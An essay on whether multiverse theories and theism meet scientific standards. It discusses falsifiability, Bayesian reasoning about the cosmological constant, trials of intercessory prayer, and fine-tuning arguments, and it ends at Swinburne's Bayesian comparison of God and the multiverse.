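Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that we may believe in copies of ourselves in parallel worlds if we like. In her view, the belief doesn't conflict with science, but it isn't science either. In *Physics alone can't answer the big questions*, she called such ideas "ascientific", a word her colleague Tim Palmer had suggested. She applied it to an unobservable, omniscient God and also to several accounts physicists have given of how the universe began, such as a collision of higher-dimensional membranes. In a 2022 video she was harsher, saying that people who write papers that assume unobservable universes are doing pseudoscience, and that people who simply decide to believe in them have a religion. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a prominent atheist, quoted this with approval in *Sabine Hossenfelder disses the multiverse* (Why Evolution Is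 True, 2022) and added that we can have no more confidence in other universes than in an unobservable God.

The science writer Jim Baggott complained in *The problem with "multiverse theories"* (Prospect, 2018) that physicists use the multiverse to fill gaps in their explanations, as Newton and his contemporaries used God. John Horgan argued in *Multiverse Theories Are Bad for Science* (Scientific American) that science can't settle whether God or the multiverse exists, so he denies neither and considers agnosticism the only sensible position on both.

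Hossenfelder (2018) also objected to the multiverse on grounds that don't depend on testing. In *Scientific Theory And The Multiverse Madness*, she imagined Newton reasoning that because he could only find the strength of gravity by measuring it, it could have had any value, and so there must be a universe for every value. Newton didn't need these universes. A physicist who replaces one measured number with infinitely many universes also needs a probability distribution over them to say which values we are likely to see. That is more complicated than the number, and in her view it explains nothing extra, so Ockham's razor, the rule against unnecessary assumptions, should remove the universes. Without the razor, she said, we could add invisible gods and angels to any theory.

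The best-known argument from testability is *Defend the integrity of physics*, by the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014). It proposed asking the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, the theory isn't scientific. This adapts the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, that a scientific theory must be able to conflict with some possible observation. Ellis and Silk feared that exempting elegant theories from testing would help pseudoscientists ask for the same exemption, at a time when politicians and religious fundamentalists were already attacking climate science and evolution. They wanted journals to consider filing speculative work under another heading, such as mathematical cosmology. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* pointed out that their rule would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous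 40 years.

*The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, 2025) revisits a similar dispute from the 1950s about cosmology as a whole. Gerald Whitrow denied that physical cosmology was a science, and Hermann Bondi appealed to Popper to argue that it was. Bondi had helped to invent the steady-state theory, on which the universe has always looked much as it does now. Astronomers later refuted that theory, which supports Bondi's view that cosmological theories can be tested and found wrong.

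### Where other universes come from

"The multiverse" covers at least four proposals, and they are not equally speculative.

The most modest multiverse claim is that space continues beyond what we can see. Light has had only about 14 billion years to reach us, and cosmologists don't expect the galaxies to stop at the limit of our view. In *An Interesting Scientific Question* (Inference, 2017), the astronomer Martin Rees argues that we can go from there to other universes in small steps. We accept galaxies too faint for today's telescopes. We also accept galaxies whose light will never arrive, because the expansion carries them away from us ever faster. He asks why we should then refuse the products of a separate Big Bang, and compares the method to curing a fear of spiders by starting with a small one a long way away. But the last step requires some process that makes Big Bangs, while the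 earlier steps only add more of what we already see.

Eternal inflation would produce a multiverse. Inflation is a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, which most cosmologists accept because it accounts well for the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. In many versions, inflation stops in some places and continues in others, so it keeps producing new regions like ours. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) argues that it is very difficult to explain the observed pattern through inflation without also predicting a multiverse. But inflation alone would not give these regions different laws of physics.

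The different laws come from string theory, which has many solutions, often estimated at 10 to the power 500. Physicists call this set of solutions the landscape. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains how the two ideas combine. Quantum mechanics lets a region of space jump, or "tunnel", from one solution to another, which starts a bubble with new constants inside the old space. The old space keeps expanding and producing bubbles forever, so even very improbable constants turn up somewhere.

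A multiverse would help explain the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. The constant is about 120 powers of ten smaller than physicists would naively expect. Janssen compares it to a dart that lands extremely close to the centre of the board but not quite on it. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large the constant could be without stopping galaxies from forming. In 1998 astronomers found that it was not zero and not far below his limit. This is roughly what we should expect if it varies from bubble to bubble and we can only live where there are galaxies. Janssen adds that string theory has not been confirmed by experiment and that the multiverse does not follow rigorously from it.

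Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement, and the usual account is that only one of them happens. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, all of them happen, in branches of reality that can no longer affect each other. These branches are not distant regions of space.

### What observations could bear on them

Collisions between bubbles would provide the most direct evidence. If another bubble had struck ours, it should have left a circular pattern in the microwave background. Cosmologists have looked for such patterns but have not confirmed one. Cai, Zhang and Guan (2025) propose a more sensitive search in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields*. Electrons in distant gas scatter the background radiation that reaches them, so astronomers could combine a microwave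 survey with a map of galaxies to partly reconstruct how the sky looks from there. They forecast that this could tighten the present limits about tenfold, under the simplifying assumption that the collision's direction is already known. If astronomers still found nothing, the reason might be that bubbles form too rarely for one to have hit ours.

The curvature of space is another test. If space is negatively curved, or "open", the angles of a very large triangle add up to slightly less than 180 degrees. *It's All Ok* (2025) reported a weak hint of this, at about two standard deviations, after combining the microwave background with a new survey of galaxies. Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) have since found a slightly stronger hint. In *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy*, they put the curvature parameter at 0.0030 ± 0.0011, where zero is flat. That is 2.7 standard deviations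 from flat, and physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. When Chudaykin's team added supernova data and let the strength of dark energy change over time, the figure fell to 0.0017 ± 0.0013, only about 1.3 standard deviations from flat.

If the curvature is real, it would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation, in which random quantum jumps keep inflation going. It would not rule out the string landscape, because a bubble that forms by tunnelling has negatively curved space inside it. Ellis and Silk wrote that negative curvature would falsify the multiverse of Leonard Susskind, one of the landscape's main advocates, but they seem to have reversed the sign, since it is positive curvature that would count against his multiverse. They were right that refuting one version of the multiverse would not refute many others.

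Theorists could also undermine the multiverse without new observations. According to one conjecture, string theory doesn't allow space to have the kind of nearly constant positive energy that eternal inflation needs. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) says that eternal inflation is impossible if the conjecture is true, so string theory and eternal inflation, which physicists combine to get a multiverse with varying laws, would be incompatible. The guide warns that the conjecture could result from a lamppost effect, meaning that theorists have only looked where they know how to calculate.

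Other tests are more indirect. Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, calculates how likely observers would be to see our constants under various theories, and finds that a multiverse fits badly with some accounts of dark matter and of the origin of life. If one of those accounts proved correct, that would count against the multiverse. He says that future experiments could confirm the multiverse or rule it out, but this seems too strong. His probabilities depend on assumptions about what life needs and how the constants vary, and a defender of the multiverse could give up one of those assumptions instead. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026), a sympathetic physicist's history, is more cautious. It says that string theory could produce many light particles called axions, but that finding them would not by itself establish a multiverse.

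Rees describes how the cosmological constant could be evidence against the multiverse. If the Earth's orbit were a perfect circle to one part in a million, we couldn't explain that by saying that life needs a mild climate, because a much less perfect orbit would do. The same reasoning applies to the cosmological constant, which is five to ten times below the level above which galaxies could not form. If all values are equally likely, that puts us between the tenth and twentieth percentile of universes with galaxies, which is unremarkable. If it were thousands of times below that level, the multiverse would be a much weaker explanation for its value.

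The weak point is the condition "if all values are equally likely". Ellis replied to Rees that nobody has a well-defined way to assign probabilities to an infinite collection of universes, or any way to test a proposed assignment. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. It is hard even to decide who counts as an observer. Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction (2018) quotes the EAGLE collaboration, a group that simulates galaxies, wondering whether an ant, a dolphin or only an astronomer should qualify, and admitting that it can't distinguish them with its model.

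Janssen says that many worlds makes the same predictions as the conventional interpretation in every experiment, so no measurement can distinguish them. An experiment could still count against it. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) treats the branches as part of what quantum mechanics describes, and allows that scientific evidence might lead physicists to reject quantum mechanics. It mentions an argument, due to Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, that gravity makes quantum possibilities collapse into one result. Observing such a collapse would seriously undermine many worlds. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects that some versions need an extra assumption about which of the many observers you are, and that no evidence could ever support this assumption.

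### Carroll's reply

In *Beyond Falsifiability*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2018) argues that debates about what counts as science start from a mistake, because scientists have never judged theories by whether they are falsifiable, although they often say they do. When the outer planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed another planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they tried the same thing, but that time Newton's theory was wrong. Falsifiability doesn't make a theory credible either. If we added to Einstein's theory of gravity the claim that gravity will become repulsive in 2100, the new theory would be just as falsifiable as the original and fit today's evidence equally well, but no sensible physicist would believe it.

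Carroll thinks Popper's criterion captures two good requirements. A theory should make definite claims, so that not every conceivable fact fits it, and we should ultimately judge it by how well it accounts for what we observe. He then sorts theories by how far out of reach a test is. Some fit every conceivable result, as Popper believed Freud's did. Others would conflict with observations that we can imagine but could never make, such as a look beyond our horizon. We could test some only with absurd equipment, like a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy, and others only for some values of their parameters. We could refute a few outright. For Carroll, the important line separates theories that fit everything, which make no real claim about the world, from all the others, which might be true.

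Carroll puts the general idea of a multiverse among the theories we can imagine testing but can never actually test. Eternal inflation with bubbles is partly testable, because if bubbles form often enough, we should see marks from their collisions. He says it would be strange if an idea were scientific when bubbles form quickly and unscientific when they form slowly. Physicists who suspect that dark energy changes over time face the same problem, since the change could always be too slow to detect, but nobody calls them unscientific. They test what they can and gradually lose interest as the remaining possibilities shrink.

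He recommends weighing the multiverse by Bayes's rule like anything else, and uses the cosmological constant as his example. Before 1998 physicists could explain its small size in four ways:

- some unknown mechanism makes it exactly zero;
- some mechanism makes it small but not zero;
- it is small by pure chance;
- it varies across a multiverse, and we live where it is small enough for galaxies.

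Most physicists favoured a mechanism that makes the cosmological constant zero. When astronomers found that it wasn't zero, that explanation failed and the others became more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist had given the four explanations probabilities of 60%, 20%, 5% and 15%, and had put the chance of a value like the observed one at zero under the first, 20% under the second and 50% under each of the last two. Bayes's rule would then raise the probability of the multiverse from 15% to about 54%, though nobody had seen another universe.

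Carroll doesn't think this settles the matter. He says our confidence in the multiverse could still be between 0.2 and 0.8 a century from now. But he holds that we have to treat a hypothesis as scientific if it might be true and whether it is true affects how we understand what we observe. The multiverse meets both criteria. If the cosmological constant varies from place to place, no formula fixes its value, and physicists who spend their careers searching for one are wasting their time.

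### Would theism count as science?

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a persistent critic of string theory, replied within days in a post also called *Beyond Falsifiability*. He objected that various hypotheses about supreme beings would satisfy Carroll's two criteria as well (Woit, 2018).

He seems to be right. Theism might be true, unless the idea of God is contradictory. It also affects how we understand what we observe, since if God chose the constants of nature, a physicist looking for the formula that fixes them may be wasting her time in the way Carroll describes. The requirement of definiteness doesn't obviously exclude theism either. "A God made the world" fits nearly any observation, but so does "there are distant regions with other laws". Carroll defends the multiverse by pointing out that we can imagine looking beyond the horizon, but a theist can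 imagine dying and meeting God. Some multiverse theories predict collisions that astronomers can look for, and some versions of theism predict that prayers for a king's long life will be answered, which Galton could check.

Woit meant this as a refutation, but Carroll could accept it. On his account, calling a hypothesis scientific only means that we should weigh it by the usual methods, and theism might do badly by those methods. But he could no longer rule out God in advance on the grounds that God's existence can't be tested. A selective sceptic who relies on Carroll to defend the multiverse therefore has to argue about the evidence for God.

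Woit's other, stronger criticism is that evaluating the multiverse is impossible, not just hard, because there is no fixed theory to evaluate. Models that predict visible collisions are scientific but wrong, and those that predict no visible effect are untestable. In the string landscape, nobody knows the full set of possible universes, let alone how to assign probabilities to them. In the comments under his earlier post, *Beyond Experiment* (2016), he offered the "Peter Woit CC theory", which is that he has no idea why the cosmological constant has the value it does. Since we exist, the value must be one that allows galaxies, and since he knows nothing else, any value in that range is as likely as any other. He pointed out that people get the same prediction from the landscape.

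Carroll's own example partly supports him. Carroll says that a nonzero constant was also fairly likely if its value is small by pure chance. In the invented figures above, the multiverse was three times as probable as chance before the 1998 discovery and still was afterwards, at 54% against 18%. The discovery favoured the multiverse over a mechanism that makes the constant zero, but it gave no reason to prefer many universes to one lucky universe. That preference has to come from the priors, or from treating our existence itself as evidence, which is also how people argue from fine-tuning to God.

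### What the shared verdict settles

The position that Hossenfelder, Ellis and Silk defend is consistent, unlike selective scepticism. Someone who holds it can't call a creator unscientific and then present a multiverse as a discovery. It also gives journals and physics departments a reason to question what they publish and fund. But it doesn't support believers who scoff at other universes, because their God fails the same test.

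But calling a claim "untestable" or "not science" doesn't make it improbable. Nobody will ever observe the galaxies whose light can't reach us, yet almost every cosmologist is sure they exist. The claim that gravity will reverse in 2100 can be tested by waiting, and almost nobody believes it. The claim that an invisible angel makes apples fall exactly as gravity would is as untestable as the claim about those galaxies, but it hardly deserves the same confidence. Ellis himself accepts claims about the unobservable insides of black holes because they follow from a theory that has passed many tests elsewhere.

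Ockham's razor does give Hossenfelder a reason to disbelieve in other universes. If needless complexity makes a hypothesis less likely to be true, then other universes, angels and perhaps God all start with low priors, and she shouldn't say that we may believe in them if we like. If the razor is only advice about keeping theories simple, it gives no reason to doubt that these things exist. She seems to want to use it to keep these ideas out of physics without saying how likely they are to be true, which leaves open whether other universes, angels or God exist.

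Her choice between science, pseudoscience and religion is also too narrow. Van Inwagen believes that we have free will, and no experiment has settled whether he is right, but that doesn't make his opinion religion or pseudoscience. Most religious people also don't say that they "just decide" to believe. They point to arguments, testimony or experiences like those Alston defended, and a critic has to say what is wrong with them.

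Horgan goes further than Hossenfelder by concluding that we should be agnostic wherever science can't decide. That is reasonable if it means admitting that we don't know, but we can't give every untestable claim an even chance, any more than we could give one to each of ten incompatible religions. Hossenfelder names six rival accounts of how the universe began, from a big bounce to a five-dimensional black hole, and an agnostic still has to decide whether some deserve more confidence than others.

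## The view that one rule gives unequal results

Many critics of religion think we should judge all claims about the world by the same rule, and that religious claims do badly when we do. This is the second half of van Inwagen's Difference Thesis. These critics don't reject everything untestable. If they are right, someone can take other universes seriously and reject God without a double standard, provided the evidence does support other universes better than God.

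### Worrall's single set of standards

In *Science Discredits Religion*, the philosopher of science John Worrall argues that scientists and believers both make claims about what the world is like, so both have to follow the same rules. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had tried to avoid conflict by giving science the facts and religion questions of meaning and value. Worrall agrees that this works, but he thinks few believers can accept it. A Christian who makes no factual claims can't say that we should love our neighbours because it pleases our creator. Once she says there is a creator, she needs evidence for him just as physicists need evidence for quarks.

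Others argue that religion explains things at a deeper level than science does. Every scientific explanation rests on something that it leaves unexplained. A nineteenth-century physicist could derive the orbits of the planets from Newton's law of gravity, but could not explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance and not the cube. A believer can say that God willed it. Worrall replies that if this explanation is exempt from the usual standards, followers of voodoo and Scientology can claim the same exemption. If it has to meet those standards, it gets no extra credit for being deep, and it still leaves unexplained why God chose the square.

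Worrall thinks the claim that God wanted an inverse-square law fails the usual standards because it implies nothing beyond the law it was meant to explain. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, by contrast, explained reflection and refraction, which were already known, and also correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which nobody had suspected. Worrall points out that physicists are just as hard on their own ideas. They gave up the aether, an invisible medium they had thought filled all space, because it made no difference to any observation, although no observation contradicts it. He is also critical of speculative physics, and remarks in a footnote that the many-worlds interpretation has very little to recommend it.

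Worrall admits an exception. If the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, and for a long time astronomers saw no shift. They said the shift was too small for their telescopes to detect, an excuse nobody could then test. Worrall thinks they were entitled to this excuse because the theory behind it had passed many other tests and better telescopes would eventually settle the matter. Defenders of other universes can also say that inflation has passed many other tests, but they can't say this of string theory.

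Del Ratzsch, who debated Worrall, doubts that a good explanation always needs an independent test. If the first astronaut on Mars found an exact copy of the Eiffel Tower, she should conclude that someone built it, even if nobody ever found another trace of the builders or could guess why they did it. Ratzsch seems to be right. Wind and rock practically never produce an Eiffel Tower, and beings who build things might, so the Bayes factor in favour of builders is enormous.

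He also objects that Worrall starts by asking for evidence and ends by asking for *observable* evidence. We learn what other people want largely because they tell us, so if God is a person, we might expect to learn about him through revelation. But people also report messages from beings that don't exist, so a believer who relies on a revelation still needs some way to distinguish it from those messages. Alston and Fales disagreed on this point.

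Ratzsch's final defence is that nobody can show scientifically that scientific reasoning works, which resembles Alston's point about the senses. Worrall accepts this, but he says that there are degrees of dogmatism, and that assuming a rule of logic is a much smaller step than assuming that an all-powerful creator exists. The philosopher Stephen Law, in *Science, Reason and Skepticism*, describes a cruder version of the argument, which he calls "Going Nuclear". Someone who is losing an argument claims that reason is itself a matter of faith, so all beliefs are equally reasonable. Law calls this selective scepticism, because the same person relies on reason when he trusts the brakes on his car.

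### Trials of prayer

If one set of standards covers everything, people should be able to test religious claims by it. Fishman wrote his paper partly in response to a 2005 American court ruling against teaching intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. Intelligent design is the view that a designer must have made some features of living things. One of the judge's reasons was that science can't consider supernatural causes. Fishman agreed with the verdict but not with this reason. He thinks intelligent design should stay out of science classes because the evidence is against it. Scientists could have found evidence for supernatural claims, such as an earth less than 10,000 years old or psychics who keep winning the lottery, but they didn't.

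Fishman gives the example of a devout Christian who prays for an amputated arm to grow back. He starts by giving God's existence a probability of 50%. He supposes that the arm would have a 90% chance of growing back if God exists, because Matthew's Gospel promises believers whatever they ask for in prayer, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if God doesn't. If the arm grows back, the probability that God exists rises to almost 100%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 9%.

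This result depends almost entirely on the nine-in-ten figure, which many Christians would reject. For someone who thinks God would restore one arm in a thousand, a single failure leaves the probability just under 50%. More cases would strengthen Fishman's argument, though. If 10,000 devout amputees have prayed and none has regrown a limb, the chance of that under the one-in-a-thousand view is only about 1 in 22,000. A believer can still say that God has a general policy of not regrowing limbs. The 10,000 failures would then not be independent and would count as little more than one, but she would no longer expect the prayer to be answered.

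Benson, Dusek and colleagues (2006), in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)*, tested prayer on 1,802 patients having heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals, divided at random into three groups. Members of two Catholic communities and one Protestant one prayed for two of the groups for 14 days, starting the night before each operation. They received only each patient's first name and an initial, and added to their usual prayers a request for a quick recovery without complications. About 33 people prayed each day, some for 30 seconds and some for hours. The nurses who checked the medical records didn't know which group a patient was in.

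| What patients heard | Did the volunteers pray for them? | Patients | Any complication within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayer | Yes | 604 | 315 (52%) |
| They might or might not receive prayer | No | 597 | 304 (51%) |
| They would receive prayer | Yes | 601 | 352 (59%) |

The first two groups did about equally well. The third did worse. Benson's team had no clear explanation for the difference and thought it might be due to chance.

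The team had designed the trial to detect a fall in complications of about ten percentage points. A rough calculation, which treats the difference between the first two groups as normally distributed, makes the result well over a thousand times more probable if the prayers did nothing than if they had an effect of that size. But it is only about 1.2 times more probable if they did nothing than if they prevented one complication per hundred patients. So the trial is very strong evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one. Around 96% of the patients expected friends, relatives or fellow worshippers to pray for them, so the trial in effect compared ordinary prayer with the same plus some from strangers. Benson's team said the trial could not show whether God exists or answers prayers.

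Earlier trials had given mixed results. *On Assessing Prayer, Faith, and Health* describes one in which coronary patients had about 10% fewer complications after volunteers prayed for them. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the patients' hospital stays were no shorter. According to *Arm Twisting With the Almighty*, another positive study lost its credibility when one of its authors went to prison for business fraud and another took his name off it. In *Prayer and healing*, Andrade and Radhakrishnan (2009) found reports that prayer helped patients, that it did nothing, that it made them worse and even that it healed them retroactively. They concluded that the research had made no progress.

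Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Divine intervention?*, say that a positive trial of prayer should persuade us less than a positive trial of a drug that resembles drugs already known to work. Different priors can justify this, as they can for the repetitions people asked for in the psychologists' studies. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, a positive result would raise a 50% probability that the drug works to 94%, but a 0.1% probability that prayer works to only about 1.6%.

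### What a loving God would do about the trial

In *Response to a Statistical Study of the Effect of Petitionary Prayer*, the Christian philosopher Richard Swinburne (2006) says that Benson's result is just what we should expect from a loving God. He says God answers prayers when people pray out of compassion for someone, whereas the people in Benson's study were praying for strangers in order to test a hypothesis. He compares God to a rich man who often gives money to good causes when people write to him about them. If the rich man hears that a foundation is paying people to write to him to find out whether letters work, he will ignore those letters.

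This is a good reply to this particular trial. It also shows how testing a person differs from testing a drug. The philosopher Noam Oren considers this difference in *The evidential challenge for petitionary prayer*, where he compares prayer with homeopathy. Homeopathic remedies would have to work by some biochemical mechanism, whereas God can decide whether to take part.

But we believe in the rich man's generosity because we know of causes that received money after sincere people wrote to him, and the believer needs similar evidence that sincere prayer works. Oren quotes Galton's observation that insurance companies, which ask about anything likely to affect how long a customer lives, never ask whether he prays. That evidence is weaker than a trial, because the companies may never have checked whether prayer makes a difference, but it concerns ordinary prayers by people who meant them.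 Swinburne himself says that most illnesses run a largely predictable course, apparently whatever people pray for. He thinks God often has good reasons to let us be ill, such as giving the sufferer a chance to be brave and other people a chance to help.

Swinburne also can't treat the trial as irrelevant if he would have welcomed a positive result as evidence. Under Bayes's rule, if one result of a test would raise the probability of a claim, the opposite result must lower it. The fall can be tiny when nobody expected the result that would have raised it, which may be the case here. The trial counts heavily against a God who gives large benefits to any patient whose name is on a list, but hardly at all against the God Swinburne describes.

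### Aliens and Napoleon

Some critics think we should discount God before getting into details like these. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, Scott Alexander imagines a society that seriously debates whether aliens helped Napoleon. Supporters of the theory could point out that an obscure Corsican won battles when heavily outnumbered, and became monarch of a country that had just sworn eternal hatred of monarchy. They could explain the lack of sightings by supposing that advanced aliens can hide, and Napoleon's eventual defeat by supposing that stronger aliens backed Wellington. Anyone who let the theory into the debate would find it hard to get rid of.

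Alexander's diagnosis is overfitting, which means using an explanation so flexible that it could have been tailored to fit any other outcome equally well. We can explain any event by saying that a powerful hidden being wanted it to happen. These explanations account for details better than ordinary ones, which always leave something unexplained. He concludes that we need to penalise such explanations from the start, or we would always end up accepting them. We usually do this with conspiracy theories, and can also object that large groups of people are bad at keeping secrets. That objection doesn't apply to aliens and gods, which Alexander thinks should make us more suspicious of explanations that invoke them.

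Bayes's rule already penalises flexible claims in much this way. Suppose ordinary history had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a career like Napoleon's, while aliens who interfered were equally likely to want any of 10,000 striking outcomes. Napoleon's rise is then ten times less probable if aliens interfered than if they didn't. The theory that they wanted exactly this outcome makes it certain, but that theory has only a ten-thousandth of the probability we gave to interfering aliens.

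The same calculation explains why the tower on Mars is different. Upstarts sometimes seize power, but wind doesn't build towers. The hypothesis of a hidden builder can overcome its penalty when every ordinary explanation makes the evidence improbable enough.

Law also urges caution because people are very bad at explaining things by hidden agents. We have used them to explain the movements of the planets, diseases, the growth of plants and the seasons. People keep proposing such beings whether or not they exist, so widespread belief in one is weak evidence that it exists.

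### Natural explanations replacing divine ones

Alexander and Law rely on the historical record. People once explained lightning by a storm god and sunlight by a sun god, and physicists later explained them by electricity and nuclear fusion. Fishman adds disease, comets and meteorites. He also mentions Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod, which some people condemned as an attempt to thwart God's will, although lightning turned out to strike the good and the wicked alike. Darwin found William Paley's argument that living things must have a designer conclusive until he discovered natural selection.

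If a hundred phenomena once credited to gods have all turned out to have natural causes, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 99% chance that the next one will too. But the rule assumes that the next case is like the others. The record is very good evidence about the next puzzling disease. It is doubtful that it is much evidence about why there are laws of nature at all, because every past success explained one part of nature by appealing to laws that govern it. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo warns Cleanthes against inferring the origin of the universe from the origin of houses. A sceptic who agrees should be equally wary of drawing conclusions about nature as a whole from explanations of things like lightning.

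Ratzsch has a different complaint. He compares the record of modern scientists, who accept only natural explanations, to that of a ruling party that wins every election because only its members can stand. The comparison has some merit, because a phenomenon counts as a success only once scientists have explained it, and their failure to explain consciousness isn't counted against them.

But scientists have often considered divine explanations. Newton let his religious views influence his account of the planets, and the young Darwin supported Paley's argument. Theories that explained more replaced these explanations, and Benson's trial was a fair test of prayer. Ratzsch adds that scientific revolutions can reopen questions that seemed closed, but physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with another natural explanation, Einstein's. The best example in support of Ratzsch's point is fine-tuning,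 which looks more striking as physicists learn more about the constants.

The record therefore counts strongly against a God who makes storms and sends plagues, but only weakly against one who made a world with laws and left them to operate. The record can support a low prior without ruling anything out. The philosopher Russell Blackford, writing for IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies, reasons this way about reincarnation. If it happened, he argues, we would have to revise much of what scientists have discovered, so all the evidence for those discoveries counts against it. He would ask for exceptionally powerful evidence but wouldn't close his mind.

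### Objections to the penalty

Alexander himself warns that people who dismissed whatever struck them as absurd would have dismissed heavier-than-air flight in 1850 and nuclear weapons in 1900. For most of history they would also have dismissed atheism, since it seemed absurd that complex living things could arise without a designer. His penalty is meant for explanations that would fit any evidence. The claim that a machine could fly was not one of these, because anyone could build one and see whether it left the ground. The risk is that someone finds a claim ridiculous first and finds the overfitting afterwards, much like the critic Truzzi knew who gave less credit to Gauquelin's results because they reminded him of astrology.

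Multiverse theories also risk the penalty. If everything possible happens somewhere, then Napoleon won at Waterloo somewhere, and no outcome could surprise us. To avoid overfitting, physicists must specify which outcomes are common and which are rare, as Weinberg did when he estimated the cosmological constant. Nobody knows how to do this in general, a difficulty known as the measure problem. Someone who dismisses God as an explanation because God would explain everything should therefore be just as dismissive when a physicist explains a coincidence by saying that it had to happen in some universe.

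A multiverse is not an agent, so the poor record of explanations that appeal to storm gods and demons doesn't count against it. But speculative theories about the universe also have a poor record. Ratzsch repeats a physicist's advice never to chase a bus or a cosmological theory, because there will be another one in a few minutes. The record of gods and demons does count against the simulation hypothesis, at least when the simulators are supposed to have wanted particular events. Such simulators are powerful, hidden and of unknown composition, which is almost exactly Alexander's description of a suspicious explanation.

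Theists can reply that God's aims, unlike the aliens', are not arbitrary. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, whom Alexander quotes, argues that a mind without limits would always want to do what is right (he also thinks such a mind is a very simple hypothesis, which Alexander disputes). If so, we can roughly predict what God would do, and he might well want conscious creatures to exist. Ratzsch adds that Christians believed the universe had a beginning long before astronomers found evidence for the Big Bang. That is a genuine prediction, but not a very impressive one. If we thought beforehand that the universe was as likely to have a beginning as not, getting this right can at most double a theory's probability.

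Expectations of this kind can also turn out false. Law asks us to imagine a supremely powerful and *evil* god. Most of us would reject the idea at once because the world contains far too much love and laughter. But if we can tell that an evil god wouldn't have made this world, Law sees no reason why we can't conclude from the amount of suffering that a perfectly good god wouldn't have made it either. In reply to a similar argument by Richard Dawkins, Ratzsch says that we have only ever seen one universe and that our expectations about the supernatural may be badly wrong. But if they are, we also can't say that God would probably want a universe with people in it, and the theist is again left with a hidden being who happened to want whatever exists.

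## The view that one rule favours God over other universes

Some theists accept the single set of standards that Worrall and Fishman want, and argue that it favours God over other universes. Their main evidence from physics is fine-tuning. If the neutron were 1% heavier, the universe would contain only hydrogen, and if it were 1% lighter, there would be only neutrons. Nothing as complicated as a cell could exist in either case. Mangan, in *The Martingale Multiverse*, quotes the physicist Lee Smolin's estimate that a universe with laws like ours had 1 chance in 10 to the power 229 of permitting life. Another estimate is 1 in 10 to the power 136. These figures assume that the physical constants could have been different and that all values in some huge range were equally likely. If physicists find a deeper theory that allows only the values we see, these calculations will be worthless.

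People who think fine-tuning needs an explanation mostly credit either a designer who wanted living things or, as Weinberg suggested, a multiverse. Anyone who rejects both can say that there is one universe and it was lucky, but luck does very badly under Bayes's rule. University of Notre Dame course notes quote the philosophers John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, who say that God is a more probable explanation than luck provided that God was not "fantastically unlikely to begin with", meaning something like 1 in 10 to the power 120. Suppose a sceptic gives God a prior of one in a trillion, gives a single undesigned universe 1 chance in 10 to the power 120 of permitting life, and thinks there is an even chance that God would make a universe with life. Given that life exists, God is then more than 10 to the power 107 times as probable as luck. So a sceptic who accepts the figures for fine-tuning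 can't avoid this conclusion just by giving God a very low prior. She needs a rival explanation, usually the multiverse.

### Swinburne's calculation

Richard Swinburne, who defended God against the prayer trial, responds to the multiverse in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse* (2012). He says an explanation is more probable if it makes the evidence likely, if rival explanations don't, if it is simple, if it fits what we know from other fields, and if it makes fewer and less precise claims. A theory of the whole universe has hardly any other fields to fit. And since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, he thinks we must choose between them mainly by simplicity.

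Swinburne calls a theory simple if it has few things, few kinds of thing, few properties and few laws, and if its mathematics is easy. He claims that God is very simple in this sense because God is one everlasting person with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom, who takes up no space. He argues that perfect goodness follows from these other properties. A person with some particular large amount of power would be a more complicated hypothesis than a person with unlimited power.

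Swinburne puts the probability that God would make a universe like ours at one half, because he thinks it would be equally good to create humans or not to. In his view, humans can choose between good and evil and so form their own characters, which makes them good in a way that God, who can do no evil, is not. But they may also do great harm. He assumes that God could have good reasons for all the suffering on earth, as he has argued elsewhere, and admits that the argument has no force if that is wrong.

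Swinburne argues that the multiverse leaves a great deal unexplained. Inflation needs a field of energy that fluctuates by the right amounts, as well as laws, including quantum theory, relativity and forces that both attract and repel. If the field has been inflating for only a finite time, something special had to start it. If it has always been inflating, it has always been infinitely large, which Swinburne considers far from simple. It is odd, then, that he thinks infinite power makes God simple. His reason is that anything spread out in space consists of many smaller things, whereas God has no parts. But he grants for the sake of argument that a multiverse is simpler than a single universe with no God.

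He then applies Bayes's rule:

probability of God, given fine-tuning = (A + B) ÷ (A + B + C + D)

The letters stand for the prior probabilities of the four situations that would give us a fine-tuned universe:

- A: God exists, and there is a multiverse with a fine-tuned universe in it;
- B: God exists, and there is only one universe, which is fine-tuned;
- C: there is no God, but there is a multiverse with a fine-tuned universe in it;
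- D: there is no God, and there is only one universe, which is fine-tuned.

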